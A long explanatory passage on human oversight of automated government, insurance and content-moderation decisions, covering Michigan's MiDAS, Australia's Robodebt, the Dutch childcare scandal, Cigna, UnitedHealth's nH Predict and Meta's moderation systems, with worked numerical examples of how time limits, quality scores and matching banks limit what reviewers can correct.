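Michigan has since banned fraud findings based solely on discrepancies that a computer identifies. On 29 January 2024 a state court gave final approval to a $20 million settlement, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024). About 3,000 people share it, an average of roughly $6,700 each before any legal costs. The agency had separately begun refunding $20.8 million after its own review.

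The federal lawsuit against individual officials achieved less. In June 2023 an appeals court granted immunity to Geskey and Moffett-Massey (*Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*, FindLaw). Without deciding whether the questionnaires and notices were constitutional, the court reasoned that earlier cases had not clearly forbidden them, because the four remaining plaintiffs could appeal at several levels before losing any money. But only about 7% of the fraud cases in the agency's review had gone through an appeal. A right to appeal is a weak replacement for human review if the notice is in an online account that the claimant no longer checks.

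### Australia: staff who objected and could not stop the debts

In 2015, Australia's Department of Human Services, which ran the Centrelink benefit offices, began a scheme that became known as Robodebt. The scheme calculated debts rather than risk scores, and it did so by routinely averaging people's annual income over time.

Suppose Megan earns A$26,000 in the first half of the tax year, loses her job and claims benefits for the second half. She truthfully reports no earnings while on benefits. The software divides her A$26,000 by the 26 fortnights in the year and attributes A$1,000 to each, including the 13 in which she earned nothing. It therefore counts A$13,000 as concealed income. The department asks her to prove otherwise, and if she can't, it demands that she repay the benefits she would not have received with that income. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford*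 (2026) describes the same calculation.

The averaging could have been harmless if officials had used it only to choose which files to examine. Before Robodebt, a compliance officer who saw a discrepancy would look at the file, contact the recipient and use legal powers to get information from the employer, according to a passage of the official inquiry's report reproduced by the advocacy group Self-Employed Australia. Under the new scheme, officers no longer had to establish that a debt existed, and recipients had to disprove it by finding payslips, sometimes from years earlier.

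Staff noticed the fault early. The Canberra Times reported that Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer in Queensland, warned that the government was "stealing" from vulnerable people and retired in mid-2017 after her warnings had no effect. Others wrote anonymously to the inquiry because they feared repercussions. According to Riotact (2023), one former employee said colleagues at a service centre had considered the averaging illegal and unfair from the first day. *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* (Macdonald, 2023) recounts that Tenille Collins, an assistant director, had already expressed reservations about the lack of testing at the proposal stage in 2014.

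These witnesses came forward after the scheme had failed, so they may not be typical of the staff, but their accounts show that some officers understood the problem and reported it. An inquiry report quoted on the law blog barnoldlaw (2022) also cites the case of a disability pensioner with a brain injury as an example of staff being unable to override automated processes.

Senior officials had written advice from 2014, from the department responsible for social security policy, that averaging might not be consistent with the law. The proposal that ministers approved in March 2015 mentioned neither the averaging nor the legal obstacle. When the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government, examined the scheme in 2017, officials misled his office about the advice. He concluded in April that the scheme was operating lawfully. He had the power to investigate and publish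 criticism, but he lacked accurate information, and the department could now cite his report to defend the scheme.

The department paused the scheme in January 2017. The public service commissioner found that Kathryn Campbell, who headed the department, allowed averaging to resume that August when she "knew, or ought to have known" that the debts might be inaccurate (The New Daily, 2024). The government stopped relying on averaging alone only after its Solicitor-General advised in September 2019 that aspects of the method did not comply with social security law.

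By then it had taken more than A$750 million from almost 400,000 people, according to The New Daily. A class action led to a settlement worth A$1.8 billion in 2020, most of it refunds and cancelled debts. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation.

The government had defended the scheme for years. Scott Morrison, the minister who took the proposal forward in 2015 and later became prime minister, testified that officials had told him averaging was established practice. The inquiry rejected this as untrue, according to the Goulburn Post. It also found that another minister, Stuart Robert, had publicly cited accuracy figures he knew could not be right. Robert replied that he was the minister who had worked to get the legal advice and close the scheme, the newspaper reported.

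In March 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that two former officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct: Mark Withnell by misleading colleagues who were preparing the proposal for ministers, and Serena Wilson by misleading the Ombudsman. The commission cleared four others, including Morrison and Campbell, of corrupt conduct. It did not refer anyone to prosecutors, partly because the law does not allow key admissions from its investigation as evidence in a criminal trial.

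The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the benefits agency consult frontline staff when designing new programmes, that managers review and respond to their feedback, and that senior managers spend time in frontline jobs. It also recommended that independent experts be able to examine the rules behind automated decisions. These measures would make it more likely that someone with power hears an objection, but they would not let an officer such as Taylor suspend a debt she believes is false.

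### The Netherlands: a flag without a reason

From 2013, the Dutch tax authority used a risk classification model to score childcare benefit claims for likely errors and fraud, and staff examined the highest-scoring claims by hand. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), staff received no information about why a claim had scored highly. One factor in the score was whether the applicant had Dutch citizenship.

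Unlike the DWP officials, who don't know that a model referred a request, a Dutch official knew that the claim was rated high risk but had to guess why. If she found nothing wrong, she couldn't tell whether the model was mistaken or she had missed something. She also couldn't see that citizenship had contributed to the score. If the screen had listed "not a Dutch citizen" as a reason for suspicion, she might have objected, or at least discounted it.

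The official could ask the parents for documents, and the agency often stopped payments in the meantime. If a signature was missing or a small contribution was unpaid, the agency could demand repayment of a whole year's benefit, often tens of thousands of euros. The agency maintained that the law required this all-or-nothing approach, and the country's highest administrative court agreed until 2019. Even an official who fully understood the score might therefore have felt bound to demand the money.

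The model flagged some families, but agency staff also chose whole groups of parents to investigate because those parents used the same childminding agency. The number of ruined families therefore does not measure the model's errors.

Parents, their lawyers, journalists and a few members of parliament exposed the scandal over several years. Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser at the agency, had written in 2017 that it had treated one group of parents unlawfully and should compensate them. Her managers did not act on the memo, and parliament learned of it only in 2020. A parliamentary inquiry that December called the affair an unprecedented injustice, and the government resigned in January 2021.

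The Dutch data protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million later that year for unlawful and discriminatory use of nationality data. The state has recognised tens of thousands of parents as wronged and offered each at least €30,000.

### Cigna: about a second per claim

The American health insurer Cigna uses a system called PxDx (short for "procedure to diagnosis") to check whether a test or treatment is on its list of those accepted for the patient's diagnosis. Claims that match go through for payment. Claims that don't match go in batches to a qualified company doctor who has the authority to approve them, but the expected result is denial.

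Drawing on internal records and interviews with former staff, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported in March 2023 that Cigna's doctors had denied over 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor said that doctors could sign off on 50 denials at a time in ten seconds without opening a patient's file. Many states require a doctor to examine a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds.

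At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take 100 hours, less than a third of one doctor's working time over two months. At a minute each, they would take 5,000 hours, or about 14 doctors working full time over the same period. Doctors could have reviewed a few files carefully within that average, but not many. Two minutes on one claim in every hundred would have taken all 100 hours, leaving no time for the other 297,000.

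Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said that PxDx is simple code-matching software, with no artificial intelligence, and that it speeds up payment to doctors. It also said that the check takes place after treatment, so it does not deny anyone care. That is a fair distinction, though the patient may then receive the bill. Matching codes against a simple list can be accurate for most claims and still be wrong about a patient with an unusual combination of illnesses, which a doctor's review should catch.

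Cigna appears to have relied heavily on patients to find its mistakes. In a 2014 internal document about adding a nerve test to the list, the company expected patients to appeal only about 5% of the denials. If patients appealed the same share of the 300,000 denials, about 285,000 would stand without another review. In March 2025 a federal judge in California allowed part of a proposed class action over PxDx to go ahead, without deciding whether the denials were wrong.

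In April 2024, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that an Israeli army system named Lavender had scored Palestinians in Gaza on how likely they were to be militants, and had marked as many as 37,000 people as potential targets for air strikes. Six intelligence officers told them that analysts often spent about 20 seconds on a target before a strike, mainly to check that the person was a man, although the army knew from a sample that about 10% of the identifications were wrong. The army denied using an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence, and said that analysts must examine each target independently. The officers were anonymous and outsiders can't inspect the system, so the 20 seconds and the 10% remain allegations.

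### UnitedHealth: a target for agreeing

A reviewer with enough time to check a tool's output can still have reason not to do so. The insurer UnitedHealth covers many older Americans through Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of the public health scheme for people over 65. Its subsidiary naviHealth used a tool called nH Predict to estimate how long a patient would need in a nursing home or rehabilitation centre after leaving hospital, based on a database of about six million earlier patients. A case manager followed the patient's progress, and a company doctor decided when coverage should end.

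In November 2023 the health news site STAT reported that managers had told staff to keep patients' stays within 3% of the predicted length, and had narrowed the target to 1% that year. Staff who missed it risked discipline or dismissal, according to former employees and internal documents.

If a case manager has 50 patients with a predicted stay of 20 days each, the predicted total is 1,000 days. A 1% target allows her ten extra days across all of them. One patient who gets an infection and needs two more weeks would exceed that, unless others leave early. This is far stricter than an override budget because it limits the number of extra days as well as the number of patients, regardless of how good her reasons are.

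The target discourages her from disagreeing with the tool, just as having to write a reason for each override did in the earlier model. With the same 40 minutes at stake, if having a disagreement count against her target is as bad for her as losing 30 minutes, she disagrees only when she is more than 87.5% sure that the tool is wrong.

UnitedHealth says that nH Predict does not make coverage decisions. It says the tool is a guide that helps staff tell families and care providers what help a patient may need, and that doctors decide on coverage by applying Medicare's criteria. Even if this is literally true, pressure could still affect the decision, because the doctor works from a file that the case manager has helped to prepare. A Senate subcommittee reported in October 2024 that UnitedHealth's refusal rate for care after a hospital stay had risen from 10.9% in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022. But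 the company made other changes in those years, so the tool may not explain the rise.

Families of two patients who had died sued in November 2023. They alleged that the tool had an error rate of over 90%, but this figure is the share of appealed denials that were reversed. They also alleged that only about 0.2% of patients appeal. At those rates, 10,000 denials would lead to 20 appeals and at least 18 reversals, with no information about the other 9,980 denials. People probably appeal when they have a strong case, so the true error rate could be much lower than 90%, though an unappealed denial wasn't necessarily right.

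In February 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed five of the families' seven claims against UnitedHealth but allowed those for breach of contract and breach of good faith to proceed. The families argue that their policies promised that doctors and clinical staff would make decisions. The judge let them seek evidence about how staff used the tool, but did not find that UnitedHealth had broken its promise.

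### The moral crumple zone

A person who has little power over a result may still get the blame for it. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compared such a person to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. She argued that the human operator nearest to an automated system can absorb the blame and so protect the reputation of the technology and the organisation behind it. Her examples include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 crash of an Air France airliner, after which much of the criticism fell on the operators and pilots.

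The Michigan plaintiffs sued Debra Singleton, who could not stop a collection, and Doris Mitchell, whose staff assembled bankruptcy files and did not check whether a fraud finding was valid. The court dismissed the claims against both because they had not approved the agency's policies or forms. It kept the claims against Moffett-Massey, who had the final say on those forms, but the appeals court granted her immunity, so none of the three was held liable.

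People can also use Elish's idea to excuse too much. A Cigna doctor who signs 50 denials without opening a file has less control than the executives who designed the process, but she can still open the files. Withnell and Wilson had considerable control, and the Robodebt findings against them concern what they themselves hid. To decide whether someone is a crumple zone, an inquiry has to ask what would have happened if she had refused. According to former naviHealth employees, a worker there who refused might have lost her job, and a colleague would have taken over her patients.

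### Would one condition have been enough?

In this table, "limited" means that the reviewer had some of what was needed to correct mistakes, but not enough to correct many of them. The entries for nH Predict and Lavender rely largely on accounts that the organisations dispute.

| Case | A step | Authority | Information | Time | Freedom from penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiDAS, decided by computer alone | No | No | No | No | No reviewer to penalise |
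| MiDAS, handled by staff | Yes | Limited | Limited | Unclear | Unclear |
| Robodebt | Limited | No | Limited | Unclear | No, by some staff accounts |
| Dutch risk model | Yes | Limited | No | Unclear | Unclear |
| PxDx | Yes | Yes | Available, seldom opened | No | Unclear |
| nH Predict | Yes | Limited | Yes | Unclear | No |
| Lavender | Yes | Yes | Limited | No | Unclear |

Michigan offers the closest thing to a test of adding a human step. The agency later reversed 85% of the findings made by computer alone and 44% of those that an investigator had also handled. If the whole difference was due to the investigators, having them handle all 40,195 automated cases would have cut the number of wrong findings from about 34,200 to 17,700, but more than four findings in ten would still have been wrong. The true effect could be smaller, because the agency did not choose the investigators' cases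 at random and may have sent them the ones with better evidence.

The power to cancel debts would have been enough to help the Robodebt recipients whose cases reached an officer like Taylor, who already suspected that the debts were false. But the scheme was designed to raise debts without an officer, so most recipients would never have reached one.

The Dutch officials would have gained less from a list of the factors behind the model's scores. The list might have revealed years earlier that the model used citizenship, which would have been valuable in itself. But once an official found a missing signature, the all-or-nothing rule would still have led to the same repayment demand.

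More time seems the most promising single remedy in the PxDx case, since the doctors already had the authority to approve claims and could open the files. But Cigna would have had to pay for thousands of extra hours and accept more approved claims. If it had given the doctors more time but judged them by how many claims they denied, they would have risked a penalty for approving claims. At naviHealth, dropping the 1% target would have removed the clearest reason to follow a wrong prediction, but a case manager would still have needed a doctor to agree with her.

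Weakness in any one of the five conditions limits how much the others can help. Suppose a wrong result gets corrected only if all five hold, and each holds in 80% of cases, independently of the others. The reviewer then corrects 0.8⁵, or about 33%, of the wrong results. If the organisation makes one condition perfect, the share rises only to 41%. If one condition never holds, the share is zero. In practice the conditions are related, since an agency that punishes disagreement will probably not give its staff much time either. But an agency that advertises its human reviewers has told us about only one of the five conditions.

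Even a reviewer with all five can correct only the cases she reviews. A Centrelink officer could have cancelled Megan's debt after one call to her old employer, but the software would have kept dividing other people's annual wages by 26.

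## How much a content moderator can change

A content moderator who restores a wrongly removed post corrects that one case, but the software may go on removing identical posts. A Centrelink officer who cancels one false debt is in much the same position. How much more the moderator can do depends on which posts reach her, which decisions she may make, how her employer scores those decisions, and whether anyone acts on what she reports.

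### Which posts reach a reviewer

A user's report does not guarantee that a person will look at a post. In March 2020 Facebook warned that it was short of moderators and that nobody would review some reported posts. The company was still giving users that message three years later, according to Axios' *Facebook's content-review black hole* (2023).

Columbia Global Freedom of Expression's *Explicit AI Images of Female Public Figures* (2024) describes one such case. An Instagram account that posted AI-generated images of Indian women published an explicit picture of a public figure. A user reported it as pornography, and Meta's system closed the report after 48 hours without a review. The user appealed, and the system closed the appeal too. Meta removed the picture only after the Oversight Board chose the case. No moderator had been given the report to review, though any of them could probably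 have settled it in seconds.

Meta has also used language models to remove posts from the review queue when it is confident that they break no rule, according to EMARKETER's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals*. Like a more precise classifier, this saves reviewers time. But if the model wrongly clears a threat, the person who reported it doesn't get a human review either.

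### Twenty-five seconds and a list of answers

A reviewer usually has to choose quickly from a fixed list of answers. Ashley Velez and Reece Young, who had moderated videos for TikTok, sued the company and its owner, ByteDance, in 2022. According to NPR, their complaint alleged that moderators had to judge a video in no more than 25 seconds, consider about 100 possible tags, and be right more than 80% of the time. Working conditions differ between sites. A moderator who spent 25 seconds on each video would review 1,152 in eight hours, and watching one three-minute video in full would take as long as reviewing seven.

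A fixed list of answers lets software act on the reviewer's choice at once and lets managers compare reviewers. But it can only contain answers that policy staff thought of beforehand. Suppose the reviewer of Tomas's election poster decides that it breaks the letter of the rule on slurs but should stay up for its historical interest. At Meta she can't give that answer herself, because only specialist teams can grant the newsworthiness allowance, an exception for posts that break a rule but matter to the public. She can remove the poster, keep it up for a reason she doesn't believe, or escalate it and lose time.

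### How a quality score discourages disagreement

Employers check a sample of each moderator's decisions against the answers they expect under the policy. Casey Newton described how this worked at a Facebook contractor in Phoenix, Arizona, in *The Trauma Floor* (The Verge, 2019). Auditors rechecked 50 or 60 of each moderator's decisions every week, and Facebook's own staff then checked some of the auditors' work. Facebook wanted 95% agreement, and the site was at about 92%.

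With a sample of 50, a 95% target allows two misses. A moderator who gives the expected answer 95% of the time has only a 54% probability of meeting that target in a given week. If, in one of the 50 sampled decisions, she deliberately departed from a rule she understood because applying it would have been absurd, that decision counts as a miss. She can then miss only one of the other 49, and her probability of meeting the target drops to 29%.

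If a moderator makes 2,000 decisions a week, each has a 2.5% chance of being in the sample, so the auditors will probably never see an isolated protest. If she departs 40 times a week from a rule she thinks is wrong, however, she should expect to lose an average of one point a week. Moderators therefore lose points mainly for consistent disagreement, which is more likely than occasional disagreement to reflect a considered objection.

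Sarah Roberts, who interviewed moderators for *Behind the Screen* (2019), recorded such an objection. A man she calls Max Breen reviewed videos for a large technology company that did not treat blackface as hate speech by default. He told her that he had argued against this about ten times in meetings with the policy staff, who always let him speak but never changed the rule.

Platforms have a good reason to score reviewers on agreement: thousands of them apply the same rules in many countries, and without a common standard, the decision on a post would depend on who reviewed it. When Ellery Wulczyn, Nithum Thain and Lucas Dixon (2017) had crowd workers judge whether Wikipedia comments contained personal attacks, agreement was only 0.45 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A moderator who follows her own conscience may also have prejudices, and scoring limits their effect too.

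Reviewers can all agree and still be wrong. In 2022 the Oversight Board examined a Croatian cartoon that portrayed ethnic Serbs as rats. About 40 of Meta's reviewers had found no violation, apparently because they thought the hate speech rule required an explicit comparison. Meta eventually accepted that the post broke the rule. If auditors had read the rule as the reviewers did, they would have marked those decisions correct and penalized any reviewer who removed the cartoon.

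An employer could reduce the problem by letting a moderator give the expected answer and separately mark the rule as wrong for this post, without affecting her score. This would not immediately help the user, but policy staff could see where many moderators independently object to the same rule.

### Escalation works in both directions

A moderator who escalates a case hands the decision to specialists, who can consider context she lacks, such as a warning from local experts, and can make exceptions. They can also overrule a front-line reviewer who has already decided in the user's favour.

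In 2022, the Metropolitan Police asked Meta to review a drill song by the London rapper Chinx (OS) that mentioned a shooting in 2017. Meta's specialists removed it from Instagram as a veiled threat. The rapper appealed, and a reviewer outside the specialist team restored his post. About a week later, after another police request, Meta took it down again. Staff removed 52 posts containing the song, and software removed another 112. The Oversight Board later reached the same result as the front-line reviewer, ruling that the removal was a mistake.

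Escalation also requires someone to receive the case. In 2026 a Meta employee said they had repeatedly tried to contact certain teams about a problem and found that the teams no longer existed (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, summarising a Guardian report).

### How a matching bank repeats one decision

Meta told the Oversight Board how it fills its matching banks, and the Board published the account in *Colombian police cartoon* (2022). A front-line reviewer identifies an image that seems suitable for a bank. For banks on dangerous organisations, two reviewers must agree before the image is added. Software converts the image into a hash, a string of data that identifies it, and stores the hash in a bank for one policy or part of a policy. The software then compares the hash with new uploads and, for some banks, also with posts already on the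 platform.

Meta sets the action for each bank. A match may lead to deletion or a warning screen, or the software may leave the post alone if reviewers have banked the image as harmless. A bank can also show guidance to a reviewer who later gets a copy of the image, so a colleague's earlier opinion may influence her before she has formed her own.

A bank can reduce the number of mistakes. If a harmless image has 1,000 copies and each reviewer has a 10% chance of wrongly removing it, having a different reviewer judge each copy leads to about 100 wrong removals. If two reviewers instead judge the image once for all copies, and their mistakes are independent, there is a 1% chance that both are wrong and all 1,000 copies come down, which averages 10 wrong removals.

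However, the wrong removals all come from one case in 100, in which an image disappears from the whole platform. Reviewers' mistakes are also not independent if the same feature misleads both. If the second reviewer repeats the first reviewer's mistake half the time, the average rises to 50 wrong removals. Because each mistake removes so much, a quick way to take an image out of the bank helps more than a slightly better way of choosing what goes in.

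### The Colombian police cartoon

In September 2020, during protests over a police killing, a Facebook user in Colombia posted a cartoon based on the crest of the national police. It showed three officers beating a person on the ground, with a caption that Meta translated as "Baton and Kick". A reviewer mistakenly added the image to a bank of images linked to criminal organisations, and presumably a second reviewer agreed. In January 2022, Meta's software matched the post to the banked image and removed it. By then the post had been viewed three times, and nobody had reported it.

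The user appealed. Meta upheld the removal but changed its reason to incitement of violence, which was also wrong. Of 215 other users who appealed the removal of their copies, 210 (98%) won. But the image stayed in the bank, so the software could keep removing it.

This overturn rate is better evidence about the decisions nobody appealed than the rate in the UnitedHealth lawsuit, because the removals all involved the same image. After the Oversight Board took up the case, Meta reversed all the remaining removals, along with the strikes and account limits that resulted. Every removal the bank entry caused was therefore wrong, which means the reviewers who handled the appeals were right about 98% of the time. If 5% of affected users had appealed (a hypothetical figure), the entry would have removed about 4,300 posts.

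Meta had a system to detect this, and the successful appeals set off an alert to its engineering team around the time the Colombian user's post came down. A month later, when the Board raised the case with Meta, nobody had re-examined the image and taken it out. The Board could not establish whether the engineers had alerted the staff who could have decided that it was harmless. Human reviewers had reached the right answer at least 210 times, but each decision changed only one post.

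### When a correction reaches the tool

Suppose Meta had put Tomas's election poster in a bank after the first reviewer missed his caption. If he wins his appeal, his post returns. But a museum that shared the same poster last week does not get its post back, and a teacher who uploads the poster tomorrow will have hers removed. Somebody has to take the poster out of the bank to keep the teacher's post up, and also find and reverse the earlier removals to restore the museum's.

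The Oversight Board asked Meta to reassess banked images that people often appealed successfully, to limit the time this takes, and to publish error rates for each policy. In *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon*, last updated in June 2023, Meta accepted the first request in part and said that more of its teams would adopt an "appeals circuit breaker". This suspends action on a group of images after a small number of successful appeals, if these make up a reasonable share of all appeals. Staff then review the images again. They can also move a harmless image to an "ignore" bank, so the software takes no action on later copies.

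Meta does not give the number of appeals that triggers the breaker. If that number were ten, the breaker would have suspended the Colombian cartoon about 200 successful appeals earlier. A breaker still works only if users appeal, so an image that few people share, or that people are afraid to defend, could stay in a bank for years.

On time limits, Meta said that teams for some established banks extract images with a high rate of appeal within 48 hours for possible re-review, and that standards would continue to differ between banks. A decent argument for different standards is that a breaker that wrongly suspends an entry for child abuse material lets that material spread, which is much more harmful than letting people see a cartoon. Organised groups might also submit appeals to trigger the breaker.

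Meta refused to publish error rates for each policy, arguing that they could confuse people because a later step may correct an earlier mistake. The Colombian case shows why that argument is weak. Appeals corrected mistakes on 210 posts, so a measure of final outcomes would have counted those posts as resolved while the entry that caused the mistakes was still active.

Outsiders know little about how far a bank's mistakes can spread. The Center for Democracy and Technology, an American digital-rights group, pointed out that Meta also takes part in a hash database that companies share to detect terrorist content (CDT, 2022). It was unclear whether Meta kept that database separate from its own banks. A wrong entry in a shared database could affect users of several platforms, and a reviewer at one platform could hardly correct it for the others.

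### Cross-check: when a removal has to wait

For some accounts, an ordinary reviewer cannot remove a post alone. Under Meta's cross-check programme, if software or a reviewer judges that a post from one of these accounts breaks the rules, it stays up until other staff have looked at it. Meta created the programme to avoid wrongly removing posts by prominent users, such as politicians, journalists and business partners.

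Jeff Horwitz revealed in the Wall Street Journal in September 2021 that Facebook's cross-check programme had covered at least 5.8 million users in 2020. In one case from 2019, a famous footballer posted nude pictures of a woman who had accused him of rape. For more than a day, moderators could not remove the post, and users viewed it 56 million times.

Meta asked the Oversight Board for advice on cross-check, its programme of extra review. In December 2022, the Board found that this review took more than five days on average, by which time most of a post's audience has usually seen it. It also found that the programme served Meta's business interests more directly than its human-rights commitments, and that Meta could not show that cross-check made decisions more accurate. The Board did not want to abolish extra review, since it can protect a journalist from a mistaken removal. It made 32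 recommendations, including that Meta hide seriously harmful posts while they await review.

In March 2023 Meta agreed to carry out 26 of them in full or in part. It promised regular public reporting and inclusion criteria that gave more weight to human rights. It refused to label the accounts in the programme, saying that this could make them targets. By then Meta had added a second route, in which software can select any user's post for extra review based on factors such as how widely it might spread. This made the protection less exclusive, but a user still could not tell whether a post she had reported was in a slower review process.

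### Language models take over review

In December 2025, Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) announced that the company would move to language models over the next few years and need less human review where models could do the work. In March 2026, Meta added that it would rely less on outside vendors. These include Accenture, whose moderators had reviewed posts by hand, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026). Meta gave repetitive reviews of graphic material as one example of work better suited to software.

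The Decoder dates the replacement of half of all human review requests to 2025. heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026), which summarises the same Financial Times article, says only that it had already happened. Neither defines "request", so half of the requests may not mean half of the difficult decisions.

In May 2026 Meta reassigned 7,000 employees to AI work a few days before planned redundancies, according to Bloomberg's *Meta Moves 7,000 Workers Into AI Roles Ahead of Job Cuts* (2026). heise online puts the redundancies at around 10% of the workforce. Constantin (2026) writes in *Meta’s AI is deleting accounts* that those who lost their jobs included people who judged accounts and appeals. Heer (2026), in *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push*, quotes a Guardian passage in which sources said that some moderation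 teams had lost half or two-thirds of their staff.

Constantin also writes that Meta said in March it would give AI more power over appeals. Meta's own announcements were more cautious. In one, Meta left the final decision on appeals over disabled accounts to people, and in the other it promised people only "a key role".

The staff who remain may influence more decisions than before. Meta says that its experts will train and evaluate the models, and someone who corrects a model's training examples changes many later decisions at once. According to heise online, the models learned from past decisions, including reviewers' decisions on appeals. If Meta had trained a model on the 210 successful Colombian appeals, the model might have learned to leave similar cartoons up. It would also have learned from the five appeals that reviewers got wrong. Moderators who only restore posts have no say in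 which of their decisions Meta uses for training.

### What is known about the 13% and the 10%

Meta's main evidence for the change is its claim that the models make 13% fewer mistakes and find 10% more violations, on average, than human reviewers. Harrison Dupré reports that Meta says these figures come from its "latest tests". Meta says it compares a model's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers, and uses the model only once it has consistently done better than the existing methods. Meta has not given the sample size, results by language or policy, or its definition of a mistake.

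The percentages are relative. Suppose human reviewers correctly remove 1,000 posts and wrongly remove 100. If "mistakes" means wrong removals, the new systems would correctly remove 1,100 and wrongly remove 87. The share of removals that are wrong would fall from about 9.1% to 7.3%, an improvement, but many users would still have reason to complain.

Moderation can also get worse for some users even if it improves on average. Suppose 70 of the 100 human mistakes were in widely spoken languages and 30 in others. If the models made 45 and 42 respectively, total mistakes would fall by 13% to 87, but mistakes in the less common languages would rise by 40%. These numbers are invented, but they are consistent with both Meta's claim and the employees' complaint that the models do badly outside English. Meta responds that the new systems cover languages spoken by 98% of people online, compared with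 about 80 languages before. Covering a language doesn't mean moderating it accurately, though a poor model might still be better than having no reviewer who speaks it.

Early results for particular policies were much better than the average. Meta reports that in tests on adult sexual solicitation, the models caught twice as many violations as reviewers and made over 60% fewer mistakes. If Meta measured mistakes the same way each time, other policies must have shown gains well below 13%, or losses.

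If the method treats whatever experienced reviewers would say as the right answer, it measures only agreement with Meta's reading of its rules, as a moderator's quality score does. A model could be scored as correct on the Croatian cartoon by making the same mistake as the 40 reviewers.

Meta's published figures offer some independent check on the test results, but not on Meta itself, because the company produces them. Since December 2025 Meta has published its enforcement precision, the share of removals that were correct. In the third quarter of 2025, precision was over 90% on Facebook and over 87% on Instagram, so about one removal in ten was wrong. By the middle of 2026 it was around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026).

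Instagram's improvement in precision is consistent with Meta's account of the new models, but Facebook's precision barely changed. Precision can also rise because a company removes fewer doubtful posts. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) reported that enforcement mistakes in the United States had halved after it changed its approach in January 2025, before most of the reviewer replacements.

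Missed violations are harder to measure. Meta estimates their prevalence by having people label samples of content, and its figures for nudity rose in 2025 after it retrained the labellers. It has since begun to use AI for this measurement too, as it disclosed in March 2026. The estimated prevalence of adult nudity on Facebook then fell from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08%, which Meta credits to language models. Meta may well be right, but the estimate would also fall if the model that measures nudity missed the same pictures as the model that removes it, even though users would still see those pictures.

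The Oversight Board's co-chairs welcomed the possible benefits, including fewer wrongful removals and less exposure of reviewers to horrible material. They also asked Meta to publish its test results so that outsiders could see how the models perform in different cultures and conflict zones (Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, in *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*). Those results would be more conclusive than further anonymous testimony.

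Human moderation was never very accurate. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg acknowledged that Facebook's reviewers were wrong in more than one case in ten. Paul Barrett of New York University calculated in 2020 that, with about three million items to review each day, this meant some 300,000 mistakes daily. A model that made 13% fewer mistakes would reduce that number by 39,000. Whether the other 261,000 are corrected depends on who remains to review the decisions.

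### YouTube and TikTok

YouTube tried a similar change in 2020, when the pandemic kept its reviewers at home, and let software remove more videos without a human check. Between April and June it removed over 11 million videos, roughly twice the usual number. Users appealed about 320,000 of the removals and won about half of those appeals, up from about a quarter before. YouTube had chosen to accept more wrongful removals rather than miss harmful videos, and it withheld strikes for many of the removals. It brought back human reviewers that autumn. The software was far less capable than today's language models, so the episode is poor evidence about their accuracy, but it shows that a platform can partly undo such a change if it still employs the reviewers.

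TikTok put hundreds of moderation jobs in Britain at risk in August 2025 as it moved towards more automation. It said automated systems already accounted for 85% of the content it removed for breaking its rules. Some of the British work was to go to other European offices and outside contractors rather than to software, so the number of jobs lost overstates how much judgement TikTok handed to machines. The 85% figure excludes posts that the software checked and left up, which moderators may never have seen.

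## Appeals against platform decisions

Users can usually appeal the removal of a post, whether software or a moderator removed it. They appeal first to the platform, and may then be able to go to the Oversight Board, a European dispute body or a court, depending on the platform and where they live.

### Four levels of appeal

| Level | Who decides | Evidence | Speed | Must the platform obey? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
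| Platform's own review | Software, a reviewer or both | The post, the account's record and sometimes the user's explanation | Moments to weeks | It is the platform's own decision |
| Oversight Board (Meta only) | A panel of Board members, with the approval of a majority | The post, statements from users, Meta's answers, public comments, outside experts | Usually months | Yes for the post, no for wider recommendations |
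| EU dispute body | Specialists at a body the user chooses | The post, if the platform supplies it, and the user's explanation | Normally up to 90 days | No, but it must engage in good faith |
| Court | A judge | Whatever the parties submit or the court orders them to disclose | Months or years | Yes |

Suppose Tomas posts a picture of an election poster, and Meta removes it because a reviewer missed his caption condemning the slur on the poster. If he appeals to Meta but can't add an explanation, the second decision rests on the same image and caption. Another reviewer might notice the caption, but a model that repeats its earlier analysis probably won't.

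If Meta rejects an appeal, the user can ask the Oversight Board to hear the case, but the Board chooses its cases and prefers those that raise wider questions. In 2022 users sent it almost 1.3 million appeals and it decided about a dozen cases, so the chance of a ruling was roughly one in 100,000. If the Board rules for the user, Meta must restore the content unless doing so would break the law.

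A court can order a platform to restore a post and pay damages, and its rulings can change the platform's rules for everyone. In July 2021 Germany's Federal Court of Justice struck down Facebook's terms on removing posts and blocking accounts. It held that Facebook had to commit to telling users about a removal, at least afterwards, and about a planned block in advance. Facebook also had to commit to giving them reasons and a chance to respond.

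Courts are slow, however. X, formerly Twitter, restricted the visibility of Danny Mekić's account in October 2023. An Amsterdam court ruled in his favour in July 2024, finding that X had breached its contract with him and broken EU law. American users have much weaker claims, because Section 230, a 1996 law, protects platforms from most lawsuits over what they remove.

### Articles 20 and 21 of the Digital Services Act

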